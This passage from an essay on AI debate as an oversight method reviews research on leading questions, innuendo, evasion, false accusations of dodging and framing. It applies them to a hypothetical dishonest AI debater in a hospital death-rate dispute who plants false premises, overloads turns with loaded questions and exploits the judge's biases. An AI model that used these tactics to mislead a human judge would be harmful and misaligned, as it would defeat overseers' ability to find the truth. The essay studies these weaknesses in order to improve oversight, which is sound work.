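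Perhaps people remembered hearing about a barn and concluded that they must have seen one. To check this, Loftus ran a fourth experiment with three groups of 50. One group answered direct questions about absent objects, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" Another answered questions that presupposed them, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" The control group answered only filler questions. A week later, these percentages said that they had seen the objects:

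| Absent from the film | Control group | Asked directly | False premise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School bus | 6% | 12% | 26% |
| Truck | 0% | 8% | 22% |
| Center line on the road | 8% | 14% | 26% |
| Woman pushing the carriage | 26% | 36% | 54% |
| Barn | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| Average | 8.4% | 15.6% | 29.2% |

The difference between the first two columns could be due to chance. The false premises had a clear effect, but about 70% of the answers in that group were still correct. Loftus also hid the five false premises among 40 filler questions so that people wouldn't notice them. In a debate, an opponent can point one out immediately.

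Some of these findings have held up better than others. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, tested the speed question on 1,204 people. "Smashed" didn't produce reliably higher estimates than "hit", or even than "contacted". The paper also lists several earlier failures to replicate the effect. Zwaan, who is now preparing a large international replication in about 20 languages, reports in *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope* that Loftus recalls people may have heard glass breaking in the film, a detail missing from the textbooks. If they did, the sound as well as the question suggested broken glass.

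The more general finding, that misleading information after an event changes what people report, has stronger support. FORRT's *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that in 2025 Wiechert and colleagues successfully replicated a related 1978 experiment. People who received misleading information identified the correct road sign less often than the controls did.

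A debate judge can reread the transcript, so distorted memory is less of a problem than it is for a witness, but the judge never saw the events and has nothing of their own to check a false premise against. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) studied something closer to judging in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*. They recorded interviews in which one student asked another a set of leading questions that probed for either extroversion ("What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?") or introversion. Other students listened to the tapes and rated the interviewee from 1 (very introverted) to 7 (very extroverted).

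Some listeners heard only the questions. They rated the respondent 4.98 after the extrovert questions and 3.77 after the introvert ones, while people who had heard no tape gave an average of 4.40. These listeners recognised that the questions were biased, and the more biased they thought the questions were, the more extreme their ratings. Swann and colleagues suspected that the listeners took the bias as a sign that the interviewer already knew something about the respondent.

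A second experiment supported this explanation. Before playing the tape, the researchers told some listeners that the interviewer had never met the respondent and had drawn her questions at random from a fishbowl, so the questions weren't based on any evidence about the respondent. Those who then heard only the questions gave nearly identical ratings after the extrovert questions (4.10) and the introvert questions (4.12).

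But the fishbowl didn't help listeners who also heard the answers. They still rated the respondent 4.76 after the extrovert questions and 3.81 after the introvert ones, because the respondent had described outgoing behavior when asked about parties and shy behavior when asked about feeling left out. The researchers also reviewed 40 interviews from an earlier study and found that respondents had accepted the questions' premises 97% of the time, whether or not they had the trait being asked about. The rate would probably be lower in a debate. Almost everybody has been both shy and sociable at some point, so respondents could accept the premises without saying anything false, and they had nothing to lose by doing so.

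Accusations are closer to what debaters do. Daniel Wegner and colleagues studied them in 1981 with newspaper headlines such as "Is Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia?" *There was not, they did not* reports that readers thought worse of a person after such a question, or after a denial like "Bob Talbert Not Linked with Mafia", than after a neutral headline. It also suggests that questions and denials may do as much damage as a direct accusation. In Kapferer's more moderate account of research on innuendo, from his writing on rumors and denials, an innuendo was less persuasive than an accusation but still left a negative impression. A news report, *Innuendo alone can fuel conspiracy theories, research shows* (2018), adds that people find implied claims harder to spot and challenge.

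However, a judge knows that a debater is trying to win, which may protect the judge a good deal. Dodd and Bradshaw (1980), in *Leading Questions and Memory*, showed 106 students slides of a car accident and then gave them written questions. Some students got four questions that mentioned things that weren't in the slides, such as bushes on a corner. Some of these students also read that the lawyer for the driver who caused the crash had written the questions. Two days later, students who had read the false premises without a named source reported seeing an average of 0.94 absent things out of four. Those who thought the questions came from the lawyer reported 0.54, close to the 0.43 reported by students who had read no false premises.

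In the second experiment, the false details appeared in an account of the accident. High school students reported, on average, 1.11 of three things that weren't there when the account came from a bystander, 0.78 when it came from the driver at fault, and 0.58 when it didn't contain the false details. Neither experiment showed a reliable difference between the biased source and no false premise, though the average was slightly higher with the biased source in both. Students in the first experiment also received explicit instructions to consider where the questions came from.

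That is encouraging for debate, since a judge can be told the same thing. Still, Kapferer reports that innuendo worked even when its source had low credibility. A judge who discounts every premise because a debater wants to win will also discount the honest debater's premises, and the judge ought to take the honest debater's question about high-risk patients seriously.

### Accept, refuse or unpack

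An honest debater facing a loaded question can accept its premise, refuse to answer, or explain what is wrong with the question, but each response gives the opponent something to use against the debater.

Accepting the premise is the most dangerous response. If the honest debater says that Southside has older equipment, the opponent can quote the answer as an admission for the rest of the debate. Southside's equipment could well be old without having cost any lives, but in reply to this question the answer sounds like an explanation for avoidable deaths. Police interrogators use the same technique. *Presupposition as investigator certainty in a police interrogation* (Gaines, 2018) analyses an interrogation that ended in a false confession. The investigators used questions with built-in premises to convey that they were certain of the suspect's guilt.

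A debater who says only "I can't answer that question as asked" briefly avoids the admission but doesn't tell the judge what is wrong with the question. The judge may then keep the premise and look for a motive behind the refusal. *Answers and Evasions* (Clayman, 2001) points out that people who notice someone resisting a question try to work out why. The opponent will suggest that Southside has something to hide.

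The honest debater's best response is usually to name the question's false premise and explain why it is false. There is some evidence that the explanation matters. Nyhan and Reifler (2021) had people read news dispatches about a fictional state senator and found that innuendo about misconduct lowered their opinion of him. An alternative explanation for the events repaired more of the damage than a denial did. Similarly, "Southside's total is higher because most of its patients are high-risk" gives the judge another explanation for the 4.1%.

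Even a good explanation might not remove the premise completely. *There was not, they did not* warns that people may forget the "not" in a denial and remember only the accusation, and suggests that a politician accused of beating his wife would do better to make no comment. In a debate, making no comment would bring an evasion penalty. The risk of forgetting is also lower there, because the judge has the transcript and decides soon afterwards. The evidence in *Did he or didn’t he?* is mixed on whether retracted accusations keep affecting people's impressions.

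The more certain disadvantage of unpacking a loaded question is that it takes more characters than asking one. "Why do Southside's surgeons lose patients whom Northside's would have saved?" takes 76 characters. The short refusal that gave the death rates for both groups of patients took 170. Barnes and colleagues limited each turn to 350 characters in their first trials. Under that limit, the dishonest debater could ask four questions as long as the one about Southside in a single turn, while the honest debater could unpack only two. The dishonest debater could then complain that the other two went unanswered.

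If all four questions rest on the same false premise, one explanation can answer them all, so a clever opponent will use four different premises. Southside's debater might have to explain why the hospital "hid" its figures, why its best surgeon "walked out" and why it "ignored" a warning, and then have no space left to compare patients who were equally ill.

### What a refusal tells the judge

How strongly a judge should treat a refusal as evidence of dishonesty depends on how many of the questions are loaded. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the judge initially thinks a debater is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. An honest debater refuses 80% of loaded questions and 5% of fair ones. A dishonest debater dodges 50% of fair questions and never faces a loaded one, because its honest opponent doesn't ask them.

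If L is the share of loaded questions among those that honest debaters face, an honest debater refuses a proportion r = 0.8L + 0.05(1 − L) of all questions. Since a debater is equally likely to be honest or dishonest at the start, Bayes' rule gives a probability of r/(r + 0.5) that a debater who has just refused is honest, where 0.5 is the proportion of questions a dishonest debater refuses.

| Loaded share of questions to honest debaters | Honest debater refuses | Dishonest debater dodges | Chance that a refuser is honest |
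| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 12.5% | 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 72.5% | 50% | 59% |

When loaded questions are rare, penalising refusals makes sense because four out of five refusals come from dishonest debaters, and a judge can correctly learn this from experience. When 60% of questions are loaded, a refusal is no longer evidence either way, and at 90% it counts slightly in the debater's favor. A direct answer is then evidence of dishonesty, because honest debaters answer only 27.5% of questions directly, compared with 50% for dishonest debaters.

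A dishonest debater can exploit a judge who never updates the first estimate of how likely a debater who refuses is to be honest. When each debater faces ten questions and 10% are loaded, an honest debater refuses 1.25 on average, while a dishonest one dodges five. If the dishonest debater then loads nine of the ten questions it asks, the honest debater refuses 7.25 on average. The judge still believes that a debater who refuses has only a 20% chance of being honest, so each extra refusal moves the judge further towards the wrong side, even though the dishonest debater's own answers are no better than before.

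Tracking the share of loaded questions would correct the judge's estimate, but a refusal would still be weak evidence. Even if 90% of the questions to honest debaters were loaded, the chance that a debater who refuses is honest would be only 59%. The judge does much better by examining each question. Suppose the share is 90% and the judge can tell loaded questions from fair ones 80% of the time. Honest debaters then refuse 57.7% of their questions while the judge considers the question loaded (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2). For dishonest debaters the figure is 10% (0.5 × 0.2), all of them fair questions that the judge mistook for loaded ones. After a refusal of a question that the judge considers loaded, the chance that the debater is honest is 85%. If the judge considers the question fair, it is 27%.

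Most of this improvement comes from recognising that the question is loaded. Only dishonest debaters ask loaded questions in this example, so once the judge considers a question loaded, there is a 79% chance that its target is honest, even before the target responds. In real debates the honest side will sometimes ask a question with a false premise by mistake, so a false premise is weaker evidence that the target is honest. But a judge who catches one should still both hold it against the debater who asked and excuse the one who refused to answer.

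These percentages depend heavily on how accurately the judge classifies questions. At 60% accuracy, the 85% drops to 68% and the 27% rises to 49%, so the judge learns almost nothing when a debater refuses a question it considers fair. The judge therefore needs to find out whether a premise is true before deciding what a refusal means. The listeners in the experiments by Swann and colleagues recognised that the questions were slanted and drew their conclusions anyway, so recognising the slant isn't enough.

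The example also assumes that the judge's mistakes are spread evenly across the questions. A debater trying to win will look for false premises that this judge can't detect, so the judge's accuracy on those questions may be far below 80%. Almost any judge who had the full table of deaths could see what is wrong with the question about Southside's surgeons. A judge who has only the two totals, 1.9% and 4.1%, depends on the honest debater's explanation and has to be willing to read it before treating the refusal as a dodge.

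## Do listeners punish evasion, and do they spare justified refusals?

Listeners punish evasion when they notice it, and an open refusal is the easiest kind to notice. In experiments that compared speakers who declined to answer with speakers who smoothly answered a different question, people thought worse of those who declined. An honest debater who openly refuses a loaded question may therefore be penalized. Listeners might make an exception when the question has a false premise, but none of these experiments tested this.

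### Dodges that go unnoticed

Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, tested how well people notice a smooth dodge. They used a mock political debate in which the second speaker always gave the same answer, about universal health care. Only the question before it changed. Some listeners heard the moderator ask about health care, so the speaker answered the question. Others heard a question about illegal drug use, which is a related subject, or about the War on Terror, which isn't. Afterwards, listeners picked the moderator's question from four options, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time. These are the percentages who picked the right one:

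| Study | Health care question | Drug question | War on Terror question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (333 people): no special instructions | 88% | 39% | – |
| 1: told to notice whether they liked the speakers | 78% | 25% | – |
| 1: told to notice whether the speakers answered | – | 69% | – |
| 2 (243 people): audio only | 82% | 54% | 70% |
| 3 (275 people): video | 84% | 67% | – |
| 4 (288 people): question not on screen | 85% | 39% | – |
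| 4: question on screen during the answer | 95% | 88% | – |

Many listeners seem to have inferred the question from the answer. In the first study, 40% of those who had heard the drug question believed the moderator had asked about health care. Rogers and Norton think people normally listen to decide whether they like and trust a speaker, which leaves little attention for checking whether he answers the question. The first study fits this explanation. People did about as badly without instructions as when they were judging whether they liked the speakers, and much better when listening for dodges.

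Between 39% and 67% of listeners without special instructions remembered the drug question, and 88% did with the text in front of them. Accounts of this research tend to exaggerate these results. Harvard Magazine's *Todd Rogers studies how people dodge questions without being detected* reports that almost nobody remembered the question, and Rogers himself told the magazine that everybody detected the dodge once the text was on screen.

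In the second and third studies, listeners also rated how much they liked and trusted the speaker and how honest and capable he seemed. On a scale from 1 to 6, he averaged 3.46 when he answered the question, 3.28 when he dodged the drug question, and 2.75 when he dodged the War on Terror question. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. The third study added a version in which he answered the health care question but stumbled over his words. Listeners rated him lower for that answer (2.78) than for fluently dodging the drug question (3.24).

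The second study suggests that listeners' failure to notice the drug dodge only partly explains why they didn't penalize it. Among listeners who had heard the War on Terror question, those who remembered it rated the speaker much lower (a correlation of −0.49). Among those who had heard the drug question, remembering it made almost no difference (0.08). Some of them presumably knew what the moderator had asked and thought health care was a reasonable thing to talk about. So the rise from 39% to 88% in the fourth study shows that people remember a question better when they can see it, but not that they think worse of the speaker, because Rogers and Norton report no ratings from that study.

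In the hospital debate, the honest debater might ask for the death rate among Northside's high-risk patients. The dishonest debater could reply that Northside's death rate was 1.9% last year, one of the lowest in the region. That figure covers all patients, so it answers a slightly different question, but it sounds confident and relevant. A judge who isn't checking whether the reply answers the question could easily accept it.

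### The cost of refusing openly

Rogers and Norton never had a speaker refuse to answer, but an earlier experiment in *Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* compared evasions with open refusals. Each of 474 students read one short exchange and rated the reply. One reply that counted as an open refusal came from a student who said "I don't know" when a professor asked whether he had done all the reading. One that counted as an evasion came from a man who was asked whether he was worried about his boss's mistakes and praised the boss for standing behind his work.

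The students rated the open refusals as less relevant, less responsive and less reasonable than the evasions. They found the evasions about as reasonable and responsive as indirect answers such as "I got through a lot of it", which convey an answer, but they couldn't agree on what the evasions meant. So they felt they had received some sort of answer but couldn't tell what it was. The average ratings for every type of reply were on the negative side of neutral.

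The refusals in the published examples are curt. "Come on, let's talk about something else" gives no reason, so the students' dislike of it is weak evidence of how a judge would react to a debater who refuses by pointing out a false premise and citing the death rates that refute it.

Replying with a question of one's own also seems to go down better than refusing. In *The economic and interpersonal consequences of deflecting direct questions* (2020), Bitterly and Schweitzer report eight experiments on this tactic, which they call deflection. HKUST (2022), the Hong Kong university where Bitterly works, describes a negotiation in which participants sold a painting to a buyer who followed a script. The sellers knew that they could charge more if the buyer already owned a piece from the same collection, so they asked. The buyer then did one of four things:

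| Buyer's reply | Price | Sellers' opinion of the buyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answered honestly | Higher | Liked and trusted |
| Refused to say | Lower than for honest buyers | Less liked and trusted |
| Asked "How much do you want for this piece?" | Lower than for honest buyers | Better than for buyers who refused |
| Lied, and the seller later found out | Better for the buyer than deflecting | Much less trusted than buyers who deflected |

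Deflection worked when sellers thought the buyer really wanted information. Bitterly and Schweitzer (2017), in a poster with the same title, point out the paradox that deflectors exploit the obligation people feel to answer a direct question while ignoring that obligation themselves.

The dishonest debater in the iceberg exchange also answered a question with a question. When asked about uneven ice, it asked about two icebergs of different densities. An honest debater can do this too. If asked why Southside's surgeons lose patients whom Northside's would have saved, it could reply, "How many of Southside's patients were high-risk?" This points the judge to the missing fact and doesn't look like a refusal. But a debater, unlike the buyer of the painting, has an opponent who will point out that the original question went unanswered.

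Listeners who notice a dodge can think less of the speaker. Fradera (2017), in *Politicians*, describes an experiment by the communication researcher David Clementson, who hired an actor to play a politician with no obvious party. In some versions of a news interview, the politician answered every question. In others he dodged one, either by switching to another topic or with a terse "no comment". Both dodges lowered trust, among 200 students and among 200 older Americans. So switching topics was not a safe alternative to refusing, at least when the switch was noticeable. The results fit those of Rogers and Norton, whose speaker also lost support when he strayed too far from the question.

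Listeners may punish a refusal even when the truth is embarrassing. John, Barasz and Norton (*Hiding personal information reveals the worst*, 2016) ran seven experiments on people who withhold information about themselves, and found that others trusted them less and judged them harshly. Discover reports that people playing employers preferred a job candidate who admitted to using drugs to one who left the question unanswered. In an experiment with 905 voters, Clementson, Zhao and Beatty (*Atoning vs. evading when caught transgressing*) similarly found that confessing first or apologising worked better for politicians caught in scandals than stonewalling, changing the subject or staying silent.

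A debater who faces a fair question about a real weakness should admit it. But when the question is loaded, this preference for candour can hurt the honest side. If listeners favour an admission over a refusal, they may think better of a debater who "admits" that Southside has problems than of one who rejects the question, even though there was nothing to admit. The false admission would still lose the debater the argument.

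### Is attacking the question evasion?

An honest debater may reject a question because its premise is false, but researchers who classify replies usually put this in the same broad group as changing the subject. The psychologist Peter Bull and his colleague Kate Mayer studied television interviews with Margaret Thatcher and Neil Kinnock from the 1987 British election campaign and listed the ways the two politicians failed to reply. These included ignoring the question, declining to answer, attacking the interviewer and attacking the question, for example by saying that it rests on a false premise.

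"Non-reply" is a neutral description, and Bull's scheme has a category for false premises. But anyone who only counts non-replies will treat correcting a false premise as no better than changing the subject, and so would a judge who asks only whether the debater answered.

The psychologist Janet Bavelas and her colleagues studied why people give vague replies, which they called equivocation. They measured how clear a message was about who was speaking, to whom, and what they were saying, and whether it answered the question. They found that people equivocated when every direct answer would have had bad consequences. If a friend asks what you think of an ugly present, you can't answer directly without hurting them or lying, so you say something vague about how thoughtful it was. On this account, a vague reply is evidence about the question as well as the speaker. An honest debater faced with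 a loaded question is in a similar position, but it can do better than a vague reply by naming the false premise.

Clayman, who analysed more than 100 British and American news interviews, calls a reply an evasion only when the people in the interview treat it as inadequate. He does this because the word implies bad behavior, and the person answering may regard the reply as a proper way to handle a flawed question. This definition is sensible for studying conversation, but it can't show whether a refusal was legitimate, because a questioner who planted a false premise will naturally treat the correction as inadequate.

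Clayman's interviews include a refusal that looks legitimate. In 1979, a reporter asked Arthur Scargill, a British miners' leader, to explain the difference between his Marxism and a rival's Communism. Scargill began "The difference is", as if to answer, but then rejected the premise, saying that the press kept calling him a Marxist although he had never described himself that way. Clayman classes this as covert resistance because repeating the interviewer's words disguised the change of direction, but he also calls it a mild case in which Scargill was proposing that the question didn't fit.

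In 1995, a radio interviewer asked a Serbian spokesman whether prisoners of war were being beaten. He called the questioning provocative and complained that it made his side look like "the most awful creatures on earth". Unlike Scargill, he could have answered directly without conceding anything, by saying no. His complaint left open whether the prisoners were being beaten.

Scargill and the Serbian spokesman both objected to what a question implied, but Scargill denied the implication while the spokesman only resented it. That difference is more informative than whether either man answered as asked, because a denial gives the judge a claim to check. A denial doesn't prove honesty, since a speaker can also deny a true premise.

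Honest caution can be even harder to tell from dodging, because both can produce the same replies. In another of Clayman's interviews, a reporter pressed John Deutch, then US deputy secretary of defense, on whether chemical weapons had harmed troops in the Gulf War. Deutch said that there had been no "widespread" use. When asked about any use at all, he denied only "offensive" use by Iraqi troops. This must have sounded slippery to many viewers. Clayman suggests that admitting exposure might have brought lawsuits, but also that the evidence might not have supported a flat denial.

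People who refuse a question nearly always explain why, and the explanations Clayman collected tend to shift responsibility away from the speaker. They say that the research hasn't been done yet, that a minute is too short for the science, or that commenting would prejudice negotiations. A refusal without a reason sounds hostile. When Treasury secretary Robert Rubin was asked about interest rates, he said that his policy for three and a half years had been not to comment on markets. This made his refusal less personal and discouraged a follow-up.

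Listeners may reject a refusal even when the speaker gives a reason for it. In the 1988 vice presidential debate, journalists asked Dan Quayle what he would do first if the president were incapacitated. He gave a thin reply about praying and calling a meeting, then said it would be improper to discuss the specifics of a hypothetical situation. The next journalist, Tom Brokaw, gave up his own question to object that this hypothetical was the reason they were all there, and the audience applauded. Quayle's opponent didn't have to intervene. In an AI debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to challenge a refusal as Brokaw did, whether or not the reason for it is sound.

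### Experiments on justified refusals

None of these experiments compares refusing a question that has a false premise to refusing a fair one. Rogers and Norton didn't test refusals. Students in the 1998 experiment read various refusals, but the researchers didn't vary whether the refusals were justified. Bitterly and Schweitzer studied awkward but fair questions. Clementson's actor said "no comment" to ordinary questions from a reporter. Whether listeners spare justified refusals is therefore an open question, and we can't assume that the penalties measured here apply to a debater who corrects a false premise.

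The nearest evidence comes from John and colleagues, who found that people thought badly of those who withheld information when the withholding was a choice. This suggests that listeners consider why somebody hasn't answered. But it doesn't obviously help an honest debater who refuses a loaded question, because the debater could say yes or no and is also choosing not to.

The wording of a refusal might matter. "I won't answer that" presents the refusal as a choice, while "I can't explain deaths that didn't happen" presents it as something the facts require. The second is closer to the explanations in Clayman's interviews, which attribute the refusal to circumstances, and it is more accurate because no truthful explanation exists. But a dishonest debater can say "I can't" just as easily, so this wording would help only while judges found it credible.

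### False accusations of dodging

An opponent can also accuse a debater of dodging a question it has answered, which is common in American presidential debates. Ohio State University's *No, presidential candidates don't usually dodge tough questions* (2016) describes Clementson's analysis of 810 questions and answers from 14 debates held between 1996 and 2012. Candidates accused each other of evasion 54 times. The accused candidate went off topic in at most 35% of these cases, so at least about 35 of the accusations were unfounded. Every accused candidate had at least mentioned the subject of the question.

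The accusers were often evading a question themselves, and Clementson suggests that candidates may accuse first to avoid being accused. He also found that many accusations followed very complex questions that allowed little time to reply. Debaters are in the same position when they have to answer four questions in a few hundred characters.

When an interviewer accuses somebody of dodging a question, even listeners who missed the dodge learn that the interviewer considered the reply evasive. Clayman gives the example of a spokesman for Ross Perot who was asked whether Perot would go out and meet voters, and who spoke at length about advertising money instead. The interviewer told him that he had given a good answer but had never answered the question. Listeners who have lost track of the question may have no reason to doubt such an accusation even when it is false.

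Clementson's experiments draw on truth-default theory, the theory that people passively believe what they hear until something, such as an accusation, makes them suspicious. In *The power of political journalists as deception detectors*, 209 voters reacted to a politician whom a journalist had truthfully or falsely accused of deception. Their view of him depended on whether they thought the journalist had a motive to deceive, and those who saw no such motive were easier to mislead. In a second experiment, with 259 voters, the politician either refuted a false accusation of evasion or let it pass. Refuting it made no difference to most voters, but it did to those who thought his manner looked especially honest or especially deceptive.

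So a false accusation can mislead people about a speaker who did answer, and denying it may not help. How much it harms the speaker is less clear, because these experiments compared true accusations with false ones and refutation with silence, but not an accusation with no accusation. Clementson and Xie (2020), in *Effects of partisan bias on perceptions of evasion in a political news interview*, made that comparison with 250 American voters and a real interview. Suspicion led to distrust, as the theory predicts, but voters reacted much the same whether or not a news outlet on their own side made the accusation.

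Accusing a politician of evasion can even increase trust in him. Grady College's *5 ways politicians benefit from really hostile media interviews* (2025) reports three experiments by Clementson and Wenqing Zhao in which partisan interviewers accused politicians from the other side of deception. In the first, the politician's supporters trusted him more when a hostile outlet accused him of dodging. In another, viewers from both parties who saw a Fox News interviewer as more hostile also trusted the liberal guest more.

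In AI debate, the judge knows that the accuser is an opponent who wants to win, so a false accusation should be less effective than one from a trusted journalist. Students in Dodd and Bradshaw's experiment similarly discounted a lawyer's questions. The judge can also reread the exchange. If the honest debater gave the death rate that its opponent asked for, the judge will see that the accusation is false.

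Rereading the transcript doesn't clear a debater who legitimately refused to answer. In the hospital case, the dishonest debater says that it asked a plain question and got no direct answer. The transcript confirms that there was no direct answer, but the debater falsely implies that the question deserved one. A judge who checks the transcript carefully, but only for whether an answer is there, will side with the dishonest debater.

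### Debate judges and voters

People usually already have opinions about the politicians they watch. Fradera reports that people who identified strongly as Republicans were less likely to notice Clementson's politician refusing to answer, while supporters of either party noticed a change of topic more often than unaligned viewers. Clementson's further analysis suggested that noticing a dodge lowers trust, and that low trust makes people more likely to notice one. An AI debater has no party or face for a judge to like or dislike, which removes some of the bias in these experiments, but the judge may still lean towards one answer. A judge who has seen only the two totals, 1.9% and 4.1%, already favours Northside, so they might be quicker to see evasion in a reply from Southside's debater, and seeing it might strengthen their preference. These experiments can't show whether this happens.

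Debate judges also differ from television viewers in that they are supposed to find the right answer, which should make them pay more attention to relevance. In Rogers and Norton's first study, asking people to check whether the speakers answered raised recognition of the drug question from 39% to 69%. Judges usually have the transcript too, which keeps the question in view, so a smooth dodge that works in a live debate may fail completely in a written one. When 48 other people read the health care answer and had to say which of four questions it fitted, 94% chose correctly.

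Checking whether replies match questions helps the honest side because a verdict compares two debaters. If the judge misses the dishonest debater's switch from high-risk patients to all patients but notices the honest debater's refusal to explain Southside's "avoidable" deaths, only the honest debater loses credit for not answering. If the judge notices both, the dishonest debater loses that advantage. The honest debater may still lose credit, though, because the check doesn't reveal which questions deserved a reply, and "They don't lose such patients" doesn't give the reason the question asked for.

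A form that asks a debate judge to score each side for evasiveness might produce suspicion that the judge wouldn't otherwise have expressed. In *Are presidential candidates impervious to deception detection?*, Clementson and Xie (2022) showed 294 voters an interview in which a presidential candidate was either honest or deceptive. When the voters listed their thoughts freely, most didn't mention deception, but when they filled in rating scales about it, they reported distrust and suspicion. Rogers told Harvard Magazine that he liked the idea, from a television debate, of having viewers tweet whether candidates had answered. If the questions were loaded, that would invite a large audience to mark down every correct refusal.

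John and colleagues found that the people who withheld information didn't foresee how badly others would judge them. A debater in training doesn't need to foresee this, because each loss after a refusal makes it less likely to refuse again. If judges penalise open refusals, training will discourage even correct ones. This would be harmless if the debater learned to do what Scargill did and phrase its correction as an answer: "The difference in deaths is due to the patients, since 80% of Southside's are high-risk." But it could instead learn to accept the premise, because in the short run that also looks like answering.

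## How far does framing sway people when the other side can answer?

When the dishonest debater opens the hospital debate with the two overall death rates, the honest debater can answer with its own frame by asking the judge to compare patients who were equally ill. Political scientists have tested how people respond to competing frames. Frames influence people most when nobody answers them, and a good answer removes much of the effect. But the more persuasive frame tends to prevail, and it may not be the more accurate one. Most of the experiments also asked for opinions that can't be right or wrong.

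### Two effects with one name

The term "framing effect" covers two things, and Druckman (2001) gives an example of each. Emphasis framing draws attention to one consideration over another. For example, people's opinions about a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether they hear it described as an issue of free speech or of public safety. Equivalence framing describes the same facts in different words, so people's choice between policies for fighting a disease can depend on whether they read about lives saved or lives lost.

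The disease example comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Participants imagined an outbreak that would otherwise kill 600 people, and chose between a program with a certain outcome and a gamble:

| Version | Certain outcome | Gamble | Chose the certain outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
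| Lives lost (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so both groups had the same two options. Most people avoided the gamble when they read about lives saved and took it when they read about lives lost.

A debater can use equivalence framing too. The Northside debater could say that Southside's patients are more than twice as likely to die, while its opponent could say that 98.1% of patients survive at Northside and 95.9% at Southside, which makes the gap look much smaller. But either debater can convert the other's figures in a sentence, and the judge can check the conversion by subtracting from 100.

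The judge can't calculate the death rates for equally ill patients from the overall rates, because the overall rates leave out the information needed. Choosing to compare all patients is emphasis framing, which is much closer than equivalence framing to what dishonest debaters did in the physics trials when they broke a problem down in a misleading way. The evidence on emphasis framing therefore matters more for debate. The evidence on equivalence framing is cleaner, because any difference in people's answers to equivalent descriptions must come from the wording, while people may have good reason to answer differently when the descriptions emphasize different considerations.

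### How large are the effects?

Tversky and Kahneman's result has held up, but at about half its original size. In the Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the disease problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The difference between the two versions was about 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 in the original. The standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. By a common convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and one of 0.5 is medium. Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers on risky choices found a smaller average effect of 0.31.

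Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from framing. In a 1982 study by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, patients, students and doctors chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better long-term survival, but some patients died during the operation. Tversky and Kahneman later reported that 18% of respondents preferred radiation when the figures gave the chance of surviving, and 44% when they gave the chance of dying. Experienced doctors were as susceptible as the other respondents.

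Researchers disagree about whether people in the disease problem respond to wording alone. People might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than the researchers intended. David Mandel (2014) found that the effect disappeared when the problem said "exactly" 200, but Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson still found the effect after adding the same word. In a debate, the opponent could remove this ambiguity by stating the whole outcome, that 200 people live and 400 die.

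*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020), a meta-analysis of 138 experiments, gives the broadest estimate for political topics. Framing had medium-sized effects on people's attitudes and emotions overall, but small effects in more realistic studies where people saw competing frames. Its effects on behavior were negligible. That last result offers only limited reassurance about debate, because a judge's verdict is a stated opinion, and changing it takes less effort than voting or giving money to a cause.

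Some of the effect of emphasis framing may be due to new information. An article that presents a rally as a safety issue may also tell readers that the group has been violent before, which is a good reason to worry. Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus argue in *Can Citizens Be Framed?*, a 2015 working paper, that information changes opinions more than emphasis does. If so, a debater who only stresses what the judge already knows will sway the judge less than these estimates suggest. Choosing which facts the judge hears will have more effect, and in most debates the judge depends on the debaters for the facts.

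Even a small effect could change many verdicts if judges are undecided. Suppose that judges' leanings follow a bell curve and that a misleading frame moves all of them the same distance towards the wrong answer:

| Correct verdicts without the frame | After a small shift (0.2) | After a medium shift (0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 52% | 40% |
| 90% | 86% | 78% |

A small shift from framing lowers the share of judges who are right from 60% to barely above 50%, but the same shift lowers a 90% share only to 86%. Framing therefore does the most damage on questions that judges find hard, which are also the questions where people most need debate.

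### What happens when both sides frame the question?

Until the 2000s, most framing experiments gave each person a single frame. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault objected in 2004 that politics rarely works this way, because opponents answer each other. They asked people whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. 85% were in favor when the question began with the importance of free speech, compared with 45% when it began with the risk of violence.

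Other people heard both arguments and tended to choose the side that fitted their broader political principles. The same happened in a second experiment, about government spending on the poor, where one frame stressed giving people a chance to get ahead and the other stressed higher taxes. Hearing both sides made people's answers more consistent with what they already believed, although some researchers had feared it would confuse them.

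James Druckman tested competition between equivalence frames in *Political Preference Formation* (2004). He gave people the disease problem and similar ones. Some answered after reading one version. Others also read a restatement in the opposite terms, such as lives lost instead of lives saved. Still others discussed the problem in groups whose members had read different versions. The usual framing effect appeared among people who only read one version, but the restatement and the mixed discussions greatly reduced it and often eliminated it. This fits the idea that a debater can undo equivalence framing by restating the problem in the opposite terms.

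Dennis Chong and Druckman carried out the most detailed test of emphasis frames in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). Adults and students read about a proposal to limit urban growth. The researchers had first asked other people how persuasive various arguments were, and used the ratings to pick strong and weak frames for each side. Preserving open space was a strong argument in favor, and building a sense of community was a weak one. Economic cost was a strong argument against the proposal. The weak argument against it was that voters didn't know enough to decide such matters. Different groups then read different combinations, some with repeated frames:

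| Frames that people read | Effect on their opinion |
| --- | --- |
| One strong frame | Opinion moved towards that side |
| One weak frame | Little or no movement |
| Two strong frames on opposite sides | Opinion stayed close to that of people who had read no frame |
| A strong frame against a weak one | Opinion moved towards the strong side |
| A strong frame against a repeated weak one | Repetition did little to help the weak side |

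A second experiment, about an extremist group's rally, gave broadly similar results. In some comparisons, a weak frame backfired when people read it next to a strong one, perhaps because the contrast made it look worse.

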